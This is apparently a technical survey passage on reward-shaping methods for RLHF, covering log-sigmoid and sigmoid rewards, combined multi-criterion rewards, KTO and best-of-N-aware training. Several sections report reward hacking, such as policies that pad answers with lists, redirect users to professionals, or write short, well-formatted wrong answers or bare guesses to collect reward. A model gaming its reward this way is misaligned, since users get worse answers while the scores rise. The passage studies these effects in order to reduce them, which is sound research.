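If people had labelled single responses as good or bad, a reward model trained on the labels would predict the log-odds of "good", and p(G = 1|y) would simply be σ(r(y)). Comparison data contain no such labels. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model this has probability σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference, so

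u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

The reference has to belong to the same prompt because the zero point of Bradley–Terry rewards is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. A single cutoff could therefore be very hard to reach on one prompt and trivial on another.

In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 2 and 4 and a reference at 2, the sampler would keep 12%, 50% and 88% of the responses at those levels. The kept responses have shares of 17%, 58% and 25%, which match the policy that the log-sigmoid produced at β = 1. At β = 1/2, a response would have to win two independent comparisons to be kept. In the paper's helpfulness experiments, β for the transformed reward ranged from about 0.14 down to 0.02, which corresponds to between 7 and 49 wins in a row, so the training target is much more selective than one that only requires a response to be good.

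### Where the slope is steep

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is the chance that the response loses to the reference. The slope is 0.98 for a response 4 points below the reference, 0.88 at 2 points below, 0.5 at the reference, 0.12 at 2 points above and 0.02 at 4 points above. An extra point of reward therefore raises the transformed reward by almost a full point for a weak response but by very little for a strong one.

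Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. With raw reward and β = 1, training multiplies the relative probability of the better one by about 10. With the transformed reward and the same β, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. They argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between these responses, and that a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. The difference between the factors grows with weaker penalties. With β at 0.1 for raw reward and 0.03 for transformed reward, values typical of the helpfulness experiments, the factors at the exact optimum are about 10 billion and 1.4.

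Far below the reference the curve is almost straight, so the transform penalizes disastrous answers no more than raw reward does. If all of a model's answers are that weak, the transform changes almost nothing. If they are all far above the reference, the gaps between their transformed rewards nearly vanish and the KL penalty dominates. The choice of reference therefore matters a lot, and Wang and colleagues advise picking a level that represents a good answer but that the model can reach. Their default is the 85th percentile of the base policy's rewards on the prompt.

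### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which contain 44,000 and 42,000 dialogues in which people chose the better of two final replies. They trained a reward model on half of each dataset and used the other half for reinforcement learning. The reward models were versions of T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM 2 XXS, a very small Google model, which they fine-tuned on the preferred helpful replies and then trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile, estimated from 64 sampled responses per prompt, and the reference for harmlessness was a stock reply along the lines of "I can't answer that".

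Two other models judged the results. One was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data but not used to train the policy. Under this judge, a response won only if it scored above the 85th percentile of base-policy responses on helpfulness, or the 95th on harmlessness. The other judge was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which chose between a response from the trained policy and one from the base policy, with each pair shown in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. Under both judges, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every level of KL.

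The log-sigmoid's advantage can't come merely from keeping the policy closer to the base model, because the comparison covers the whole range of KL. The judging is weaker evidence, since no people rated the answers and T5-XXL may share some of the training reward model's mistakes because it learned from the same preference comparisons.

At matched KL, the log-sigmoid policy's rewards were also more tightly bunched, with fewer very low and very high scores. The shape of the curve predicts this, and the scores came from the same reward model that guided training, so the result confirms the mechanism more than it shows that the answers improved. A more informative comparison, between those scores and T5-XXL's, showed that the transform reduced over-optimization, most visibly among the responses with the highest training scores.

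The paper also measured how often models showed two habits that reward models tend to score highly whether or not they improve an answer. Models trained on raw reward often wrote lists on helpfulness prompts, and on harmlessness prompts they often told the user to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional. Both habits were much rarer with the transform. But researchers had found these habits by studying models trained on raw reward, so the test would have missed any new shortcut that the log-sigmoid encouraged.

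An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the method separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as theory predicts for a constant shift. Applying the log-sigmoid without the reference, which sets the cutoff at zero for every prompt, did worse than using the raw reward. The log-sigmoid flattens the reward while the answers are still poor if the cutoff is too low for a prompt, and leaves the reward almost unchanged if the cutoff is too high.

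### A test with a weaker penalty

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the same transform on a different model, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma2-2B. They trained it with PPO on prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback, again using an 85th-percentile reference. The training reward kept rising while the win rate fell, so the log-sigmoid did not prevent reward hacking.

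The log-sigmoid did prevent a collapse. After one pass through the data, the model trained on raw reward won 0.1% of length-corrected comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, while the log-sigmoid model won 47.6%. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the starting model scored 4.56, the raw-reward model 1.93 and the log-sigmoid model 4.82. So reinforcement learning with the log-sigmoid left the model roughly as good as before. A plain sigmoid, without the logarithm, did considerably better in the same test.

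The weak KL penalty may explain much of the difference from the earlier results. Fu and colleagues compared the transforms only at β = 0.005, about a quarter of the smallest value in Wang and colleagues' helpfulness experiments. In a separate test with raw reward, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. The log-sigmoid's slope above the reference is small but never zero, so if the penalty is weak enough, training can still push the policy towards answers that exploit the reward model.

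### Adding log-sigmoids as a logical AND

Designers often want answers that are good in several ways at once, such as helpful and harmless. The usual method is a weighted sum of the rewards, which allows a high score on one property to make up for a low score on another. Wang and colleagues instead condition the base policy on the answer being good on every property. If the judgments are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is

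u(y) = Σ log σ(r_i(y) − r_i,ref).

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Measured from the references, the raw rewards of both responses add up to 4.39, so training on the raw sum doesn't favour either. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so at β = 1, training on the summed log-sigmoids multiplies the odds of the balanced response against the uneven one by 1.8. For the uneven response, a small improvement adds 0.55 to the sum per point of raw reward on its weak property, but only 0.01 per point on its strong one.

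The independence assumption is that, for a fixed prompt and response, knowing the verdict on one property doesn't change the probability of the verdict on the other. Helpful answers can still be harmless more or less often than unhelpful ones. The assumption could fail if, for example, judges who are strict about one property are also strict about the other. The ranking in the example above would still hold, because under any dependence the balanced response is good on both counts at least 80% of the time and the uneven one at most 45%. In closer cases, dependence can reverse the ranking. Under independence, a response with chances of 60% and 60% is good on both counts 36% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a response with chances of 40% and 100%. But if each judge either approves or rejects both properties of the first response, it is good on both counts 60% of the time.

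To test the sum, Wang and colleagues trained on helpfulness prompts with both reward models. They tried nine weightings for the raw-reward baseline and reported the best. A response won if T5-XXL scored it above the base policy's median on both properties. Policies trained on the summed log-sigmoids won more often than the baseline, and the gap was largest at high KL, where reward hacking damaged the baseline most. They also had more balanced scores, while the raw sum often produced a high score on one property and a low score on the other.

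Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest combined score, for k up to 191. An increasing transform of a single reward never changes which response ranks first, so the improvement they found with two rewards must come from how the log-sigmoids combine them. The measure of success suited the method, since the references in this test were also medians of the base policy's scores. They also adjusted the references to the task, using medians here and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement learning. Lowering one reference makes that reward flatten sooner and shifts the effort to the other reward, so the references act much like the weights in an ordinary sum.

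Maura-Rivero and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, tried a different concave curve on the same kind of data. They left the helpfulness reward unchanged and replaced a harmlessness reward r with log(1 + r) above zero and 2r below it. The resulting Gemma 2B model beat one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards in 75% of the untied comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. When they removed the steeper slope below zero, helpfulness fell severely because the model often dodged the question. Removing the flattening above zero made little difference.

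In this case, penalizing bad answers mattered more than discounting very good ones. The log-sigmoid, by contrast, is never steeper than raw reward. The threshold was zero on every prompt, so a fixed cutoff doesn't always cause the harm seen in Wang and colleagues' ablation. But the baseline was a single unweighted sum, and doubling the slope below zero gives harmlessness more weight, so a better-weighted sum might have closed part of the gap.

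### When the separate rewards are 0 or 1

Summed log-sigmoids act as an AND only if the rewards are graded. If each reward is either 0 or 1, a straight line matches each curve at both values, so the sum is equivalent to a weighted sum of the original rewards.

Weighted sums can fail badly in this setting. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. They responded by adjusting the weights throughout training, giving more weight to rewards that lagged behind.

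A rule that depends on the rewards jointly, such as taking their minimum, can stop a high reward from making up for a low one. With 0/1 rewards, the minimum is a strict AND, which gives a reward only if every condition holds. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for correctness on mathematics problems with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. Training the open model Qwen3-4B on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.634. Training it on the minimum of the two rewards gave 0.219, and the average response shrank to 9 tokens. A long correct solution gets no reward under this rule, so only short responses that happen to be right are rewarded, and the model learned to write just a guess.

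Li and colleagues avoided the collapse by making correctness essential and brevity a bonus. A correct answer earned half the reward, a correct and short answer earned all of it, and a short but wrong answer earned nothing. This rule reached 0.581 with responses 44% shorter than those from training on correctness alone. An AND makes every condition essential, so a model that rarely meets them all at once has little to learn from.

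Multiplying graded scores is a softer alternative. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety, each from 0 to 1, and the training reward was the product of the two scores. A clearly unsafe answer got zero reward however helpful it was, but a refusal that offered useful alternatives could still get a high reward. In a controlled comparison, the new method was safer than refusal training on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The comparison changed the whole safety-training method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

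The product treats risk differently from the summed log-sigmoids. At a fixed safety score it is linear in helpfulness, so it creates no aversion to uneven helpfulness. It only makes each score count for more when the other is high. *C-MORAL* (2026) applies similar rules to molecule design, using a geometric mean or a smooth minimum because a plain average let the model improve one chemical property at the expense of another.

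### RVPO and the soft minimum

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, developed a rule at Apple for prompts with many criteria. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and RVPO standardizes each reward by the group's mean and standard deviation, as GRPO does. If Z_1, …, Z_M are one response's standardized scores, its combined score is

A = (1/λ) log[(1/M) Σ exp(λZ_j)], with λ below zero.

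This is the entropic objective of risk-sensitive control, applied to the scores of a single response instead of to rewards across random outcomes, so it penalizes uneven scores. A response with scores of 2 and −2 has the same mean as one with two zeros, but at λ = −1 its combined score is −1.33 instead of 0. The attitude to risk here is about unevenness between criteria, much as it was about unevenness between prompts for the curves on success probability.

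The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote its scoring criteria. Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on separate medical prompts with 5 to 17 criteria each. GPT-4o mini marked each criterion as met or unmet. The table gives average HealthBench scores over five runs, first for the best checkpoint in each run and then at the end of training. GDPO, the method Montero and colleagues set out to improve, averages the standardized scores.

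| Way of combining the criteria | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardized scores (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| One overall score from the judge (GRPO) | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Hard minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
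| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

At 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum reached 0.254, compared with 0.207 for GDPO. Its lead over the other alternatives was much smaller, with the hard minimum and the single overall score both within about 0.01. Its benefit was clearer at the end of training, when GDPO had lost most of its gains at the two larger sizes and the soft minimum had kept more of its own. Even then, two other methods did slightly better than the soft minimum at 7 billion parameters.

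The results are sensitive to λ. The best schedule moved it gradually from −0.5 to −2. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, this schedule ended with a score of 0.204, while starting from −1 ended with a score of zero. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule using HealthBench itself, which favours their method at that size, though they used it unchanged at the other two sizes. A simpler fix may work about as well. In another single run, GDPO ended with a score of 0.213 when it multiplied each criterion's standardized score by the criterion's stated importance.

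The soft minimum also probably doesn't help by concentrating on the hardest criteria. When each criterion is either met or unmet, standardizing gives a score of −3 for failing a criterion that 90% of the group meets, but only −0.33 for failing one that 10% meets. The soft minimum therefore mostly penalizes a response for missing something the model usually gets right. This fits the paper's measurements from the 3-billion-parameter runs, where the consistently weakest criterion got 1.009 times an equal share of the weight under the soft minimum and 0.922 times under the hard minimum.

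Any rule that emphasizes low scores can also amplify a bad judge's errors. When Montero and colleagues randomly flipped half the verdicts on that weak criterion, the criterion's weight rose to 2.10 times an equal share under the hard minimum, but only to 1.19 times under the soft one. HealthBench scores barely moved in either case. The errors were random, though, so a model couldn't learn to exploit them. The test doesn't cover a judge that reliably rewards an irrelevant feature of the text.

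## Sigmoid rewards and reference points

The log-sigmoid reward is the logarithm of the chance that a response beats a reference response. Without the logarithm, the reward is that chance, σ(r − r_ref). It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve that is convex below the reference and concave above it. Fu and colleagues, who also tested the log-sigmoid with a weak penalty, call the sigmoid reward Preference As Reward (PAR).

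The two curves differ mainly in how they treat bad answers, as their slopes show:

| Reward minus reference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Slope of sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.018 |

The sigmoid's slope is the log-sigmoid's slope multiplied by the answer's chance of beating the reference. For strong answers that chance is close to 1, so the slopes are nearly equal. For an answer scored four units below the reference, the chance is 1.8%, so improving a terrible answer to a merely bad one barely raises the sigmoid reward.

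Whether the sigmoid favours risk depends on the reference. With a reference of 2, the earlier 50/50 gamble between rewards of 0 and 4 is worth the same as a sure 2. With a reference of 0, the sure 2 is worth more (0.88 against 0.74), and with a reference of 4, the gamble is worth more (0.26 against 0.12). The sigmoid therefore encourages a weak model to gamble, because its answers mostly fall below the reference, and a strong model to be consistent, because its answers mostly fall above it.

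### Counting wins

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average sigmoid over a policy's responses is its expected win rate. Training on the sigmoid is therefore risk-neutral in win probability, while training on the log-sigmoid is risk-averse. Suppose one policy's responses all have a 50% chance of winning, while half of another's have a 10% chance and half have a 90% chance. Both policies win half the time, so they have the same average sigmoid. But the second policy's average log-sigmoid equals that of a policy whose responses all have a 30% chance.

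Raw reward measured from the reference is the log-odds of winning, which grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a family of objectives that covers both log-odds and win probability. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed this family in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Its objectives maximize the average of Ψ(probability of winning) minus a KL penalty, where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Setting Ψ to the identity makes that average the expected win rate. Setting it to the log-odds gives, under Bradley–Terry, the same optimum as DPO, a popular method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward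 model.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which proposes a separate method despite its name, repeats the warning that DPO, the log-odds version, can overfit and in effect ignore the KL penalty when people almost always prefer one response to another. A bounded Ψ limits how much any response can gain, but a weak enough penalty can still fail to restrain the policy.

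### How Preference As Reward performed

Fu and colleagues tested PAR in the same experiment as the log-sigmoid, using about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples, and in a second set of runs using 43,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Their reward model, also built from Gemma2-2B, ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. To calculate each reward, they compared the response's score with the scores of ten responses from the starting model, then averaged the sigmoids of the differences. Using a single reference response worked about as well, but a sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

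They compared PAR with raw reward and seven alternatives. Three change the reward model: WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates length from quality, and a third penalizes large scores while the reward model is learning. The other four transform the reward model's output. The table shows length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

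| Training reward | After one pass (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| Penalized reward model | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Clipped to one deviation from running mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8 | 69.4 |

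(PAR's "best" checkpoint scores below its last one because Fu and colleagues chose it by win rate on a different test set.)

The sigmoid finished first, but the paper's abstract overstates its lead as at least 5 points. The lead over min–max rescaling was 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction. More importantly, the sigmoid has no advantage in the right-hand column, because training on raw reward produced an equally good model at some point before further training ruined it. The sigmoid kept the model near its peak for longer. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, PAR kept its win rate while the win rates of min–max rescaling and WARM fell.

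They write that reward hacking is still "ultimately unavoidable" if training lasts long enough. The formula for the KL-regularized optimum suggests why. With their β of 0.005, it multiplies the odds of choosing a response 4 units above the reference reward over one 2 units above it by exp(0.101/0.005), or about 600 million. Their measurements also show that the reward model becomes unreliable well before the sigmoid flattens. Win rates tracked the predicted preference probability up to about 0.8 and then fell. For a single response, 0.8 corresponds to a reward 1.4 units above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope.

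### KTO and prospect theory

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) uses a similar curve for a different purpose. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, started from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. The theory values an outcome z relative to a reference point z₀:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and −c(z₀ − z)^α for losses.

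Tversky and Kahneman's value curve has an exponent, α, and a multiplier on losses, c. In their 1992 experiments, the median values were α = 0.88 and c = 2.25. With these values, the curve is concave for gains and convex for losses, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the exponent numerically unstable in training, so they replaced the curve with a sigmoid.

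KTO learns from stored responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Its outcome z is log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which measures how far training has raised a response's probability. The reference point z₀ is KL(π‖π₀), the average of z over the policy's own responses. Because sampling from the policy is slow, KTO estimates z₀ by pairing stored responses with the wrong prompts from the same batch. A desirable response contributes σ(b(z − z₀)) and an undesirable one σ(b(z₀ − z)), where b sets the steepness.

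Ethayarajh and colleagues say that b controls risk aversion, but the term has a different meaning in KTO. Because KTO averages over a fixed dataset, the curve affects how evenly training spreads probability gains across the stored examples. With b = 1, raising two desirable responses to 2 units above the reference contributes 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76. Raising one to 4 units and leaving the other at the reference contributes 1.48. Neither total depends on whether the model's newly generated answers vary in quality.

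The flat ends also have a different purpose. They make KTO largely ignore a desirable response that the policy has made very improbable, because its label may be wrong. A drawback acknowledged in the paper is that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. After adjusting for the number of examples, the recommended weights for desirable responses are 1 to 1.5 times those for undesirable ones, so they don't reproduce human loss aversion. The suggested weighting is reversed for tasks such as preventing toxicity.

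To test the curve's shape, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback for one pass. The S-shaped version scored 53.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 52.6 on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. A log-sigmoid version scored 42.5 and 43.2, and a linear version scored 42.0 and 6.1. The linear version's low score on BIG-Bench Hard is weak evidence against risk neutrality, because a linear loss has no lower bound and training can keep reducing it by pushing the probability of an undesirable response closer to zero.

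KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, which is that people overweight the probability of extreme outcomes. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) added a version of this by clipping each token's probability ratio and regularly updating the reference model. On instruction-following, training on fresh samples had given win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on stored data, and these changes closed that gap using the same stored data. The psychological explanation depends on the assumption that people misjudge the probabilities of text as they do the probabilities of gaining or losing money.

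### A curve from the Inada conditions

At a 2026 workshop, Maura-Rivero and colleagues presented a method that uses a reference-point curve based on the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions economists make about utility. In their example, more bread always adds utility, but each extra piece adds less. The value of another piece falls towards zero as the amount of bread increases without limit, and grows without limit as bread runs out.

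The logarithm meets all these conditions, but it is undefined for negative rewards. Their harmlessness curve, described earlier, therefore uses a shifted logarithm above zero and a straight line below it. That threshold and the line's slope of 2 came from a search on validation data. The resulting curve does not meet the last condition, because its slope never exceeds 2. It is also concave everywhere, with a kink at the threshold that resembles prospect theory's loss aversion.

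Four units below the threshold, this curve has a slope of 2, over a hundred times the sigmoid's. That makes it a better fit for a harmlessness reward, where the worst answers matter most and a sigmoid would give little incentive to improve them.

The 75% win rate on harmlessness overstates the measured gain because it excludes ties, which made up 55% of comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win gives 61%. The curve has no upper or lower bound, so boundedness can't explain the results, but the extra weight on harmlessness might.

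### Attitude to risk or steadier training

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's success mainly to stable training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each response's reward with that prediction. Large, variable rewards are hard to predict, and the critic's errors affect the policy's updates. In their runs, the critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with raw reward.

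The paper's two theorems add little support for the sigmoid. The first bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)² when each token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1. The experiments used γ = 1, where that bound is infinite. The second proves that the sigmoid gives a less noisy gradient than any random reward with the same average, such as a coin toss that pays 1 with probability σ(r − r_ref). But any fixed reward gives a less noisy gradient than a random version of itself with the same average, so the theorem is no reason to prefer the sigmoid to raw reward or the log-sigmoid.

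Min–max rescaling and standardization are both linear at any given moment, so neither adds an attitude to risk, yet one finished at 67% and the other at zero. Dividing by the full range of rewards shrinks them more than dividing by the standard deviation does, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger and the critic's targets smaller. Fu and colleagues also tried GRPO, which has no critic, and saw no reward hacking even with raw reward. PAR was only slightly better than raw reward with GRPO. Most of the gap between 0.1% and 70.8% therefore probably comes from scale and stability.

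The curve's shape seems to matter as well as its bound. A steeper sigmoid centred 3 units above the reference is as bounded as PAR, but the model trained with it learned more slowly at first and hacked the reward later. Clipping failed too, perhaps because its limits rose with the running mean. Flattening at a fixed, fairly low reward seems to help. But any increasing curve with an upper bound must eventually flatten, so the bound and the caution about high rewards are partly the same property.

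The comparison with the log-sigmoid doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm, because the two methods used different reference points. The log-sigmoid's was the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards, while PAR used the rewards of ordinary responses. For rewards far above the reference, raising the reference by 1 unit makes either curve about 2.7 times as steep. The log-sigmoid's higher reference therefore strengthened the incentive to raise already high scores, separately from any effect of the logarithm.

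Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PAR independently in *GEOALIGN* and found small gains at most. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with GRPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, PAR raised a judge's average score from 0.835 to 0.849 for the smaller model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the larger one. On mathematics with 0/1 rewards, accuracy fell by 0.5 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.2 for the larger. These mathematics differences must come from chance or implementation details, because with two reward values the sigmoid is equivalent to a straight line, which GRPO's standardization cancels. They are therefore a useful check on noise.

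The dialogue gains may also be noise. The reward model's average scores were only about 0.05 before training and 0.08 after, and a sigmoid is almost perfectly straight over such a narrow range. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first, GRPO would have cancelled nearly all of the sigmoid's effect here too.

A cleaner experiment would give the sigmoid and log-sigmoid the same reference and compare them at equal KL. It would also test a straight-line reward, rescaled in every batch to match the spread of the sigmoid rewards, which removes the curvature but keeps the size of the signal. Another version would replace the sigmoid with the coin toss from Fu and colleagues' theorem, which adds noise but keeps the expected objective and its attitude to risk. Running each version with and without a critic would show how much the results depend on the critic's errors. If attitude to risk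 matters, the curves should produce different spreads of answer quality under an independent judge, especially among the worst answers. If stability is the main cause, training should stay stable about as long with the rescaled line as with the sigmoid, and fail sooner with the coin toss.

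## Matching the reward curve to how samples will be used

The log-sigmoid and sigmoid experiments mostly evaluated models on one sampled answer per prompt. A deployed system may instead draw N answers, score them with a reward model and show the user only the best one (best-of-N). Safety evaluators may judge a model by the worst of N answers (worst-of-N), since someone who wants harmful output can keep trying. For the earlier policy that earns 0 or 4 with equal chance, the best of four answers averages 3.75 and the worst averages 0.25. A policy that always earns 2 gets 2 either way. Both policies average 2 per answer, so training on the average reward favors neither, even though the first is better under best-of-4 and the second is better under worst-of-4.

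Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, fit the reward curve to the procedure that will select the answers.

### A reward for any procedure

Let T be the procedure, and let T_π be the distribution of the answers it returns when it samples from policy π. Balashankar and colleagues measure success by a win rate W(π), the chance that an answer from T_π scores higher than one from T_π₀, with ties counting as half. Both policies go through the same procedure. The training problem is to maximize

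W(π) − β·KL(π‖π₀).

The penalty applies to π itself because the model should stay useful for other tasks, where its answers may be used without any selection. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also prefer win rates to expected reward, since developers train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons.

For any procedure T, some transformed reward R gives the ordinary KL-regularized problem the same optimal policy π*. The proof takes one line: set R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)), and the formula for the optimum returns π*. By itself this says little, because the same trick would produce a reward for almost any policy. The more useful result is a pair of equations that R and π* must satisfy if T is smooth enough to differentiate:

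π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β),

R(y) = ∂W(π)/∂π(y), evaluated at π = π*.

The second equation sets an answer's reward to the rate at which W rises as the policy gives that answer more probability. For single samples, this rate is the answer's chance of beating a base-policy answer. Under best-of-N, an answer matters only when it is the best of its set, so making a mediocre answer slightly better adds almost nothing to its reward.

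R and π* depend on each other. Solving for them alternately is impractical because a language model has far too many possible responses, and alternating might not reach the optimum. Balashankar and colleagues therefore use a three-step approximation.

### Calibrate, transform, train

The first step replaces each reward with its quantile among the rewards of the base policy's answers to the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues draw 100 base answers per prompt, and the quantile u of a new answer is the fraction of them that it scores higher than, again counting ties as half. Unlike PAR's sigmoid reward, the quantile depends only on the order of the scores, not the margins between them, so any increasing transform of the reward model's scores leaves it unchanged.

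The second step applies a curve Φ to the quantile, and the third runs KL-regularized training with PPO on Φ(u).

If ties are rare, the quantiles of base-policy answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, for any reward model. The win rate and KL of the exact optimum then depend only on Φ, β and the procedure, so a designer can compare reward curves by calculation before training.

The same simplification gives the ideal curve for best-of-N. Let F(v) be the chance that an answer from the trained policy has a quantile of at most v. All N of its answers fall at or below v with probability F(v)^N, while the best of N base answers has density N·v^(N−1). The win rate is therefore

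W = 1 − ∫₀¹ F(v)^N · N·v^(N−1) dv.

Extra probability at quantile u raises F(v) for every v above u, and differentiating gives

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv.

The slope of this curve is N²·F(u)^(N−1)·u^(N−1), which grows with u, so the curve is convex. For worst-of-N the slope is N²·(1 − F(u))^(N−1)·(1 − u)^(N−1), which shrinks as u grows, so that curve is concave. At N = 1 both slopes are 1, so both curves reduce to the straight line for single samples.

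F depends on the policy that the curve produces, so Balashankar and colleagues found these ideal curves by iteration. For training they used a simpler family, Φ_t(u) = sign(t)·e^(tu), which is convex for positive t, to suit best-of-N, and concave for negative t, to suit worst-of-N. In their calculations, t = 5 did almost as well as the ideal curve for best-of-2, and t = 10 for best-of-4. The corresponding values for worst-of-2 and worst-of-4 were −5 and −10.

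The table shows how much each curve rewards a small gain in quantile, relative to the same gain at the median. The ideal curves are for a strong KL penalty, where F(u) is close to u.

| Curve | Slope at 10th percentile | At median | At 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| log u | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e^(10u) | 0.018 | 1 | 55 |
| Ideal for best-of-4 | 0.00006 | 1 | 34 |
| −e^(−10u) | 55 | 1 | 0.018 |
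| Ideal for worst-of-4 | 34 | 1 | 0.00006 |

A curve that is convex in the quantile need not be convex in the reward. If the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution, e^(10u) is convex in the reward only up to about the 92nd percentile. Above that, the curve flattens because base answers are so sparse that another point of reward barely changes the quantile. If u is estimated from 100 stored answers, every answer that scores higher than all of them gets u = 1, so the curve is completely flat above the best stored answer.

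With 0/1 rewards, calibration also lets the curve set how hard training pushes on each prompt. If the base policy succeeds with probability p, a correct answer has u = 1 − p/2 and a wrong one has u = (1 − p)/2. The gap is always 1/2, but its position depends on p, so the curve can stretch it more on some prompts than on others. Under e^(10u), the transformed gap is 55 times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9, which suits best-of-N because only one answer needs to be correct (the event that pass@N counts). Under −e^(−10u), it is 55 times as large at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.1, which suits worst-of-N because every answer needs to be correct.

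### Gains in inference-time win rate

Balashankar and colleagues tested best-of-N on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on summaries of Reddit posts, and worst-of-N on Anthropic's harmlessness data. They used PaLM 2 S for the policies and reward models. The baselines were PPO on the raw reward, IPO (which targets the single-sample win rate), and BoNBoN and BOND, which both imitate best-of-N. They trained at several penalty strengths between 0.01 and 0.09 and compared win rates across the resulting range of KL.

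| Task | Procedure | Curve | Largest gain over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-4 | e^(10u) | 3% |
| Summarization | Best-of-4 | e^(10u) | 8% |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-4 | −e^(−10u) | 5% |

On both best-of-N tasks, the advantage was larger at N = 32. The same curve also worked at different values of N. On helpfulness, e^(5u) and e^(10u) both beat the baselines at N = 2, 4 and 32. Exponential curves also won under a different procedure, which resamples until an answer scores above the base policy's 85th percentile, up to a limit of 32 times.

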